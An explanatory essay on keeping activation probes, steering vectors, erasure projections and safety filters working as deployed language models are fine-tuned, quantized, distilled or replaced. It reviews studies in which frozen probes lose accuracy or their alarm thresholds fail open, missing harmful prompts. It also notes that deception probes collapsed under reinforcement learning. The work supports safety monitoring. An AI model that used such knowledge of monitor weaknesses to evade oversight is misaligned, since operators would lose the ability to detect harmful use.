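# Why Cheap, Recomputable Safety Interventions Matter When Models Keep Changing

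## Safety tools attached to a model, and the updates that change it

A large language model generates text using billions of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training. The companies that run these models usually attach safety tools to them, such as a detector that flags requests for help with a cyberattack, or a correction that shifts the model's internal state while it runs. Engineers fit many of these tools to one version of one model, so a tool may no longer fit after the model's owner trains it further, compresses it to save money, or replaces it. A safety tool is recomputable if a fixed recipe can produce a new version of it from the new model, and cheap if the recipe takes little computing time and few newly labeled examples.

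### Layers, activations and four kinds of tool

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. A token's vector therefore contains more and more information about the surrounding text as it passes through the layers. An activation is one token's vector at one layer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download, has 28 layers, and each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers.

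No engineer assigned a meaning to any of the 3,584 numbers, but training tends to arrange activations so that inputs that differ in some property, such as harmfulness, lie apart along a direction. A simple way to find that direction is to run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is the safety direction. If activations had only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), the safety direction would be (2, 0).

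A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads activations and scores an input for a property. In symbols,

score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a vector of fitted weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, a prompt whose activation is (2.5, 4) scores σ(0.5), or about 0.62. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, takes x from the last token of the prompt. The linear probes that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe average w · x over all the tokens instead. Either way the attraction is the price. The model has already computed its activations in the course of answering, whereas reading every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the bill. Google DeepMind now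 runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

A steering vector changes behavior. It is a fixed vector v that the operator adds to activations at run time:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength. An operator who wants a model to refuse dubious requests more readily might use the safety direction as v. With α = 0.5, the activation (2.5, 4) becomes (3.5, 4), which lies further toward the harmful side. The later layers then process the prompt as if it were more harmful than it is.

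An erasure projection takes information out. Someone who uses a model to screen job applications, for instance, may want its later layers to work without the applicant's sex. The projection is a linear map that removes whatever a linear classifier could use to read the concept. In the simplest version u is the difference between the averages of the two groups, scaled to length 1, and

x′ = x − (u · x)u

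In the two-number example, u is (1, 0), so (2.5, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the harmful and harmless averages both become (0, 1). When the averages are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower training loss, under the usual convex loss functions, than a guess that ignores the input. A nonlinear classifier may still find the concept. More careful versions of this method also use the covariances of the activations to change everything else as little as possible.

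A filter is a classifier that blocks or flags what goes into a model or comes out of it. Its rule is

block if s(text) > τ

where s is the classifier's score and τ is the alarm threshold. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5, a model that the company launched in June 2026, runs under safety classifiers that check each request and then the response as it forms. When a classifier declines a request, the customer's software receives the label "refusal". The score can come from a separate language model that reads the text or from a probe that reads activations. Kramár and colleagues also describe a cascade of the two, with two thresholds: a prompt passes if the probe scores it at or below the lower one, the alarm goes off at or above the upper one, and in between a larger language model decides.

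These tools depend on the underlying model to different degrees. The vectors w, v and u are lists of coordinates that have meaning only in the coordinate system of the model that supplied them. Duan writes that activation monitors "are tied to the representation geometry of a specific checkpoint", where a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Filters that read only text are easier to move between models, but they have no access to the model's internal state. They still depend somewhat on the model, because an output filter receives different text when the model's writing changes.

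### Thresholds and errors on ten prompts

Suppose a probe scores ten prompts. The five harmful ones get 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five harmless ones get 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. A prompt raises an alarm if its score is above the threshold. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful prompts that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that do.

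| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.28 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

Each row is an operating point, and choosing one means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each attack caught. Real services need far lower false-positive rates than a test with ten prompts can measure. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day raises 10,000 false alarms daily. Kramár and colleagues therefore choose thresholds that minimize a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, giving the most weight to false alarms on benign traffic, and Duan reports recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

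AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ten prompts form 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88.

If an update to the model halves every score, the prompts stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. But the highest score is now 0.475, below the threshold of 0.50, so the alarm never sounds. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores the old operating point exactly. Because an update can make a probe useless at its current threshold without reducing its ability to separate the two groups, some operators would want to keep a set of benign reference prompts and run them through each new model to see how the scores have shifted.

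### What an update does to the weights

An update is any change to the deployed model. Duan counts only changes that keep the same architecture and tokenizer, so that layer 12 before the update corresponds to layer 12 after it.

Fine-tuning resumes training on new examples, such as a company's support transcripts. The usual algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the error on those examples. It can change every weight in the model, though each change is typically small. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, fine-tuning replaces it with W + ΔW, where ΔW can take any form.

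LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does restrict it. The original W stays fixed and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the change:

W′ = W + BA

At rank 16, the setting Duan uses, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, that means training about 115,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. LoRA limits the rank of the change but not its size, so the update can still be large. The operator can keep B and A as a separate adapter and load it at run time, or merge it by adding the product BA to W permanently. Both options compute the same thing, apart from rounding. "Merging" can also mean combining several fine-tuned models into one, in the simplest case by averaging their weights.

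Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 distinct values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. On an evenly spaced grid with a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.437 becomes 0.4, and no weight within the grid's range moves by more than half a step. Quantization is meant to make the model smaller and faster, not to give it new behavior. Some schemes round the activations as well. QLoRA quantizes the base model, commonly to four bits, and trains a LoRA adapter on top.

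Distillation trains a second model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and has its own weights, which don't correspond entry by entry to the teacher's. Its activations may also differ in length. Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google, has activations of 2,304 numbers, so their dot product with a probe fitted on Qwen's 3,584-number activations is undefined. Distilled models are ordinary products. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, describes GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a voice model from July 2026, as distilled.

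A checkpoint release replaces one saved copy of the weights with another. The new copy may be the same model after a few more hours of training or an entirely new model, and the version number doesn't reliably show which.

### How often deployed models change

Anthropic launched twelve generally available Claude models between February 5 and November 9, 2026, or one about every 25 days. Five of them were Opus models, from Opus 4.6 in February to Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol. It also offers developers a model name, chat-latest, that points to a recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI introduced the name on May 28 and replaced the model behind it on June 24, August 6 and October 7, so developers who use chat-latest got a different model each time without changing their code.

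Many updates have modest aims. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates involving GPT-5.3 Instant within two weeks in March 2026, and the later one mostly concerned tone and teaser-like phrasing. Even modest updates can have unintended effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The change concerned the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. The number of flags alone can't establish whether the model's output has become worse or the filter is reacting differently to a new style of output.

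Customers can avoid some of these changes by staying on a fixed model ID. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind an ID never change and that an updated version gets a new ID. The systems around the weights can still change, and Anthropic counts safety classifiers among them. Access to a model ID also ends when the model is retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired; Claude Opus 4.1, launched on August 5, 2025, was retired exactly one year later. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but may give about two weeks' notice for preview models. Fine-tuned versions become unavailable when their base model is retired.

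Customers of closed models generally can't read activations, so the developers have to maintain the probes, steering vectors and projections. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model has to maintain them too. These hosts aren't forced to retire a model, but they do much of their own quantizing and fine-tuning.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on live usage in a cycle that takes about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, the team collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs evaluations to check for regressions and, if the results are good, deploys the new checkpoint. Speed matters because the training works best when the data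 come from the same model that is being trained. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company says it releases new versions "frequently throughout the day".

Few developers work like this, but if a safety team needed a full day to refit and check a probe on such a model, its probe would always be four or five checkpoints old.

### Keep, repair or recompute

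A frozen tool is one that engineers fitted on the old model and apply unchanged to the new one. It is stale when its performance has fallen below a stated criterion. Duan counts a loss of 0.05 in AUROC as a big drop and any AUROC under 0.70 as an operational failure. After each update, the operator needs to know whether the frozen tool still works. If it doesn't, the operator may be able to repair it by resetting the threshold or trying realignment, which maps the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates so that the frozen probe can be applied to them. If repair fails, the operator can refit the tool, which means fitting it afresh, with labels, on the new model's activations. Whichever option the operator chooses, including leaving the tool alone, they still need to verify the tool on the model that is now running.

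How much computation it takes to recompute a safety tool depends partly on the kind of mathematics behind it. A closed-form method uses a formula to calculate its solution directly from means and covariances, with no iterative training. The safety direction is closed-form because it is the difference between two averages, and the same activations always give the same result. An optimization-based method improves its solution in many small steps, usually by gradient descent. Kramár and colleagues train their probes this way, with 1,000 passes over the full training set, and the results for the nonlinear probes depend partly on the random starting point.

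## Whether a frozen probe still separates harmful from harmless inputs

Resetting the threshold can't fix a probe that no longer ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. Most studies of frozen probes therefore report AUROC, which measures this ranking. The results seem contradictory at first. Some probes worked almost as well after the model was retrained on 800,000 examples, while others became unreliable after a small LoRA adapter was added.

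### Shifts, stretches and rotations

If someone runs many prompts through a model, the activations at one layer form two clouds of points, one harmful and one harmless. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that the harmless cloud lies around (0, 0) and the harmful one around (3, 0), and that both clouds are round, with a variance of 1 in every direction. A probe with w = (1, 0) reads the first number and ignores the second. If the clouds are also Gaussian (bell-shaped), then

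AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random prompts, and the difference between two independent scores with variance 1 has variance 2. Here d is 3 and AUROC is 0.983.

A shift that moves both clouds equally changes every score by the same amount, so AUROC stays at 0.983. It also stays the same if the clouds and the distance between their centers grow by the same factor. But if the clouds become twice as wide and their centers don't move, d falls to 1.5 and AUROC to 0.856.

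If the update rotates the harmful cloud 30 degrees around the harmless one, to (2.6, 1.5), the centers are still 3 apart. But the frozen probe uses only the first coordinate, where they are now 3 cos 30°, or 2.6, apart. AUROC falls slightly, to 0.967, and refitting the probe to point at the new center would restore it to 0.983. AUROC falls further at larger angles, to 0.933 at 45 degrees, 0.856 at 60, and 0.5, or chance level, at 90. In this example, a rotation of about 45 degrees produces the 0.05 loss that Duan calls a big drop. A weaker probe, with an initial AUROC of 0.90, would lose that much at 36 degrees.

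Angles between activation vectors can mislead people used to three dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so a safety direction that has turned by 35 degrees still points mostly the same way as before.

The loss in AUROC depends on the shape of the clouds as well as the angle, and real clouds aren't round. Suppose the clouds have a standard deviation of 3 along the second number, and the update rotates them rigidly by 30 degrees. Some of that extra spread now lies along the direction the probe reads, and AUROC drops to 0.856. If the clouds had no spread along the second number, the same rotation would shrink the distance between the averages and the spread of the scores by the same factor, so AUROC wouldn't change.

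### Base-model probes on chat and reasoning models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both the angle and the loss, starting from four base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. Each has two successors: the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model, and a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with the company's larger model, DeepSeek-R1. In this kind of distillation, the student starts from the base model's weights, so its layers and coordinates still correspond to the base model's and a frozen probe can be applied to it.

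The training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, one harmless prompt is about how to kill a Python process, and its harmful counterpart is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos averaged the activations of each prompt's last eight tokens, trained a logistic regression on those from the base model, and tested it on types of prompt it hadn't seen. Tsatsos used the layer that worked best on the training prompts.

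| Base model | Successor | Rotation of safety direction | AUROC on base model | Same probe on successor | Refit probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
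| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The largest loss among the eight frozen probes is 0.011, and five did slightly better on the successor than on the model they came from. But the 95% interval for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs from a loss of 0.045 to a gain of about 0.04, and Tsatsos considers the intervals too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training data. Harmful and harmless inputs are also easier to separate in the successors than in the base models, so an operator who keeps the old probe gives up as much as 0.033 compared with refitting it, even if it works as well as before.

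The size of the rotation did not predict the loss. All five rotations of more than 30 degrees came with changes between −0.011 and +0.010, and the two smallest, of about 17 degrees, came with gains of 0.027 and 0.006. Tsatsos also calculated how much of the available separation d each frozen probe kept. If the clouds were round, a probe would keep a share of cos θ after a rotation of θ, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The probes actually kept 88% to 98%. One would expect this if the safety direction had turned partly toward directions in which prompts vary little, but the pattern rests on only four model families and doesn't hold consistently for the chat models.

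To test whether the training affected the safety direction in particular, Tsatsos used the same method to build 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. Most came from dividing the eight groups of test prompts into two arbitrary halves. Under distillation, the control directions rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more in every family. So directions in these models generally seem to rotate 30 to 35 degrees when the models are retrained with DeepSeek's recipe.

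A probe might also do little more than detect keywords. To check, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best of them, which counted short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, and the base-model probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. The probes' advantage was less consistent on OR-Bench, a benchmark of benign requests that sound harmful, which Tsatsos paired with toxic requests. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, with a margin of only 0.03 for Llama. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests, and 38% to 68% after Tsatsos moved them to the distilled models.

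The updates also did little harm to the probes on OR-Bench, where AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. But three of the four probes had an AUROC below 0.75 there before any update, so they would have been too weak to include in Duan's benchmark.

### Duan's benchmark

Duan started from two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained probes for four tasks. The harmfulness probe separates harmful from harmless prompts in WildGuardMix, which has human-readable harm labels. The privacy probe is meant to detect personal information in text. The high-stakes probe uses synthetic templates. The probe Duan calls refusal-compliance separates safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, which Tsatsos also used.

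Duan fitted each probe at six layers, with five random subsamples of the training data, then froze it. Twelve updates per model would give 2,880 combinations, or cells. Some quantized versions of Gemma weren't publicly available, which left 2,520.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Loss of 0.05 or more | AUROC under 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, bitsandbytes (8-bit and 4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
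| Quantization, GPTQ and AWQ (weights only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, W8A8 (weights and activations) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter loaded at run time | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is so wide that the exact cutoff for a big drop hardly matters. Duan tried cutoffs from 0.03 to 0.07, and the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. This is probably because quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. The two LoRA rows are nearly identical, so the damage must come from the adapter, not from how the operator serves it.

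Duan concludes that fine-tuning a quantized model is especially risky, but some of the difference between the QLoRA and LoRA rows could come from the training data. The LoRA rows average over three adapters (general instructions, safety and privacy), while the QLoRA row comes from a safety adapter alone.

Results differed even more between tasks than between kinds of fine-tuning. Across all updates, privacy probes had a big drop in 57.1% of cells, harmfulness probes in 35.9%, high-stakes probes in 21.0% and refusal-compliance probes in 7.9%. These averages include the quantization cells, which account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. That is few enough to put narrow bounds on the rates for fine-tuning alone. Of the 420 fine-tuning cells for each task, at least 82% had big drops for privacy probes, between 50% and 54% for harmfulness probes, and at most 12% for refusal-compliance probes.

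Some of this spread comes from the AUROC scale, which compresses differences near 1. The median refusal-compliance probe started at 0.993 and the median privacy probe at 0.848. Under the Gaussian formula, a 30-degree rotation would lower the first by 0.010 and the second by 0.035. But compression explains only part of the gap. Converted back into d, the median changes correspond to a loss of roughly 8% of the separation for refusal-compliance and 31% for privacy. Duan suggests that personal information such as a phone number is a fine-grained surface detail, which a model may represent along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model to remove personal information from text, so they may have altered the very features the privacy probe uses.

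Harmfulness probes lost the most under safety training and only 0.017 under privacy training. This pattern can't be a general rule, because refusal-compliance probes stayed fairly stable under the safety adapters.

The evidence comes from two models, four datasets and a handful of trained adapters, so the number 2,520 makes it look broader than it is. The five subsamples and six layers of one probe aren't independent tests, and neither are the run-time and merged versions of one adapter. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning appears in both models and should hold up, but I would be surprised if the exact percentages did.

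### Drift and lost information

A frozen probe can fail because the updated model no longer represents the distinction in a linearly readable form, or because the distinction has moved to a direction the probe doesn't read. Refitting the probe can distinguish these cases. In 42 cells, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model's activations and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to 0.948. In most of these cells, then, the distinction was still present but had moved. Duan also got stale probes working again through realignment, without new labels.

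In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found much faster drift in small models whose training continued. Frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 training steps. The information was again intact, and a linear map plus a constant shift, fitted on pairs of old and new activations, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. The rest required stretching and skewing along roughly 16 to 64 directions, so a single angle misses much of how training changes activations.

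Training can also remove the information a probe relies on. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to bring its activations closer to a reconstruction of them. The model predicted text as well as before, but both the old probes and freshly trained ones were less accurate, so refitting wouldn't have helped. An operator who checked only the model's ordinary performance would have missed the problem.

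A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model often works on its chat version too. The autoencoder learns a set of directions, called features, and closely approximates any given activation by adding up a few of them. Tsatsos cites a test by Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. But for the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed chat activations poorly.

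Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that features remain useful after fine-tuning, but that different inputs activate them. In a case study of refusal, they found base-model features that came to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model, and confirmed by intervening on these features that they affect refusal. If this is common, a probe's scores can change, for better or worse, even when it still reads the right coordinates, because harmful prompts now activate a different mix of features.

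### Directions across the training of OLMo

Most developers release only finished models, but OLMo checkpoints are available from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and direct preference optimization (DPO). In SFT, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and in DPO, it learns to prefer the better of two answers. Researchers can use these checkpoints to see when in training a direction moves.

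In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tracked how training changed the direction that separates test-like prompts from ordinary use in OLMo 3. The directions at the SFT, DPO and final reasoning checkpoints had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other (angles under 4 degrees). Their similarity to the base model's direction was only about 0.72 (44 degrees) in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (34 degrees) in the 32-billion-parameter model. Almost all the change after pretraining happened during SFT.

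For harmfulness, Maruyama and Pace found the same pattern in an exploratory study of 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They computed safety directions at layer 15 for seven kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime. The directions changed markedly between the base model and SFT, but those from the SFT, DPO and final chat checkpoints clustered tightly. The directions for all seven kinds of harm moved at about the same time, as did the average activation of harmless prompts. This fits Tsatsos's finding that the safety direction rotates about as much as unrelated directions, so most of the movement is probably a general reorganization of the activations.

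*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a concurrent study that compared frozen probes with refit ones at each training stage of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refit probes had opened by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This suggests that a developer who fits a probe after SFT will have to replace it less often than one who fits it on the base model.

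Yet directions can turn without much effect on AUROC. Maruyama and Pace took directions from the later part of pretraining and applied them unchanged to the post-trained checkpoints, where they still separated the two groups well. But their controls showed that AUROC was already about 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, including near random initialization, when the model can't have learned anything about harm. AUROC at those checkpoints dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 after a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, so the directions had largely been detecting words. A probe that relies on vocabulary could survive many updates because every version of the model has to represent which words are in the prompt. High AUROC after an update is therefore better evidence that a probe still detects harm when the test prompts were written to defeat keyword matching, as in XSTest.

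There is little evidence on whether a frozen probe survives reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested checkpoints whose only training after pretraining was reinforcement learning. The base probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but the models had barely changed either. The average cosine similarity between a prompt's activations before and after training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main results because they had changed too little to test the probe. Reinforcement learning can have much larger effects. In at least one run without any penalty for triggering a detector, the performance of deception probes collapsed outside the training domain. A probe on a model like Cursor's Composer, which gets a new round of reinforcement learning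 every few hours, may therefore not hold up as well as the one in Tsatsos's preliminary run.

### Why the studies disagree

Tsatsos found almost no loss after heavy retraining of base models, while Duan found frequent losses after light fine-tuning of finished ones. One would expect the opposite from the OLMo evidence. Shire and Kim's own measurements make this more puzzling. They tested a frozen probe on 16 updates between public models, and AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cells of their main analysis, although in the worst case the false-positive rate at the old threshold rose from 1% to 15%.

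The two larger AUROC studies differ in nearly every choice that might matter.

| | Tsatsos | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Four base models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | Two chat models, 2 and 7 billion parameters |
| Update | Instruction tuning or distillation | LoRA, QLoRA or quantization |
| Prompt format | Raw text | Chat template |
| Activation | Average of last eight tokens | Final token |
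| Layer | Best on training prompts | Six fixed layers |
| Data | XSTest, with OR-Bench as a second test | XSTest and three other datasets |

I think much of the disagreement comes from differences in the datasets. On XSTest, which both used, Duan's probes had a median loss of 0.005, and at most 12% of the fine-tuning cells showed a big drop, which is close to Tsatsos's result. The heavy losses in Duan's benchmark come mainly from privacy and harmfulness probes trained on other datasets. Shire and Kim also cite a study of privacy guardrails by Das and Fioretto, which found that probes from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B were less accurate in most layers of its chat version. But accuracy depends on the threshold, so some of that loss may not reflect worse ranking.

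There is good evidence that the choice of which token to probe matters too. A language model computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, and produces its answer from the last position. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and moved probes between the two versions. Probes that read the text itself lost an average of at most 0.15 in d at any depth. Probes at the last position of the prompt lost an average of between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. A loss of 1 would lower the AUROC of a probe with a d of 2.5 from 0.96 to 0.86.

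Many of Laubrock's text probes had the maximum measurable score, so small losses would not show, but the result also held for short chat messages, which were harder to classify. Duan reads the final token of a chat-formatted prompt, where post-training seems to change the most. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of text without a chat template, which dilutes the final token's contribution.

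Probes that read the last token sometimes keep working after a model is updated. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted truthfulness probes at the last token on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. On the fine-tuned and chat versions, these probes came within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes fitted on those versions, and were often better. The directions for refusal, by contrast, had very low similarity between the base model and its successors. This is consistent with the stability of Duan's refusal-compliance probes, because those sort prompts into safe and unsafe, and Duan's models had already learned to refuse before the first update. Duan's probes that read the model's response lost more than those that read the prompt, 0.082 against 0.030, so moving away from the prompt's final token isn't enough to protect a probe.

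Layer choice looks less important. Tsatsos repeated the transfer at every layer of every model, using the safety direction as a simple probe, and the largest loss was 0.030. Duan's losses after LoRA appeared at most depths. Choosing the best layer may help a little, but a poor choice of layer alone can't explain a big drop in half of the harmfulness cells.

The remaining possible explanations are the models and the training. Duan's models are smaller on average, and the adapters may have changed them a great deal, especially if the training data were narrow. None of these comparisons varies model size, update size, the chat template or token position while holding the rest fixed. A fairly easy experiment would be to refit Duan's harmfulness probes on the original model with Tsatsos's eight-token average, then run them on the LoRA-adapted models with and without the chat template. If the probes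 no longer degraded, operators could avoid much of the staleness by reading different tokens. In the meantime, anyone who has kept a probe's labeled test prompts can run them through the updated model and measure the probe's AUROC without new labels.

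## Alarm thresholds after an update, and the checks that detect a shift

A probe can keep its AUROC after an update and still raise far too many alarms, or hardly any, because AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. An operator who rechecks only the AUROC will miss this failure.

### How the alarm rate changes while the ranking survives

Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of benign prompts sets the threshold at 2.33, because 1% of the distribution lies above that value. Harmful prompts score 3 on average, with the same standard deviation.

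Suppose an update multiplies every score by 1.1 and then adds 0.5. The threshold is now only (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above the benign average, and 4.8% of benign prompts exceed it. The table also shows an update that subtracts 0.5 from every score.

| | Benign scores | Harmful scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | mean 0, deviation 1 | mean 3, deviation 1 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
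| Scores × 1.1, plus 0.5 | mean 0.5, deviation 1.1 | mean 3.8, deviation 1.1 | 4.8% | 91% | 0.983 |
| Scores minus 0.5 | mean −0.5, deviation 1 | mean 2.5, deviation 1 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |

Neither update changes the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. But a service with a million harmless prompts a day would go from 10,000 false alarms to 48,000 after the first update. After the second, false alarms would nearly disappear, which might look like an improvement, but the probe would miss 43% of harmful prompts instead of 25%.

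A shift changes the false-positive rate by the largest factor when the threshold is strict, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. The update that raises a 1% false-positive rate by a factor of 4.8 raises a 5% rate by a factor of 3, to 14.9%.

### What happened in 16 public updates

Shire and Kim trained harmfulness probes on the older model in each of 16 pairs of public models. They set each threshold so that at most 1% of a stored set of benign prompts scored at or above it, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the newer model. Two of the pairs have results on two datasets, which makes 18 cells. In this study, a frozen threshold "fails closed" if the false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if that rate falls to half or less.

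A 1% threshold depends on a handful of unusually high-scoring prompts, so a single test could easily be misleading. For each cell, Shire and Kim therefore trained five probes and split the benign prompts 1,000 times, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it.

Phase 1 covers seven updates. Six turn a base model into its chat version, and the seventh replaces the Llama 3 8B base model with the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The threshold failed closed in eight of the nine cells. Phase 2 covers nine updates, eight of which start from a model already trained for chat. In its nine cells, the threshold failed closed in two, failed open in one, and stayed within the limits in six. The table shows seven of the 18 cells.

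| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
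| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.1 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first four rows use a different dataset from the last three, so true-positive rates aren't comparable between the two groups. The Mistral update in the first row had the largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%. That is a factor of 15, but the table lists 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions. The same update also had the largest change in AUROC of all 18 cells, at only 0.0058.

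In all ten cells that failed closed, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, so the problem there was extra false alarms, not missed attacks. The exception is the update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, where detection fell from 0.738 to 0.365. This update also changed how the model encodes token positions and removed a limit on how far back it can attend, so the new weights may not be the only cause. One case can't show how common such failures are, but they are especially easy to overlook because the false alarms that would have prompted complaints almost stop.

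The two phases differ in their datasets and input format as well as in the type of model, so comparing them doesn't establish that updates to chat models are safer than updates to base models. Phase 1 gave both models raw text, while Phase 2 gave chat models their usual template and averaged only over the user's tokens. Shire and Kim also used a rule fixed in advance to select the updates in Phase 2 but not in Phase 1. In a variant of Phase 2 where the probe used the last token and its layer was chosen again, no threshold failed closed, but two failed open that hadn't before.

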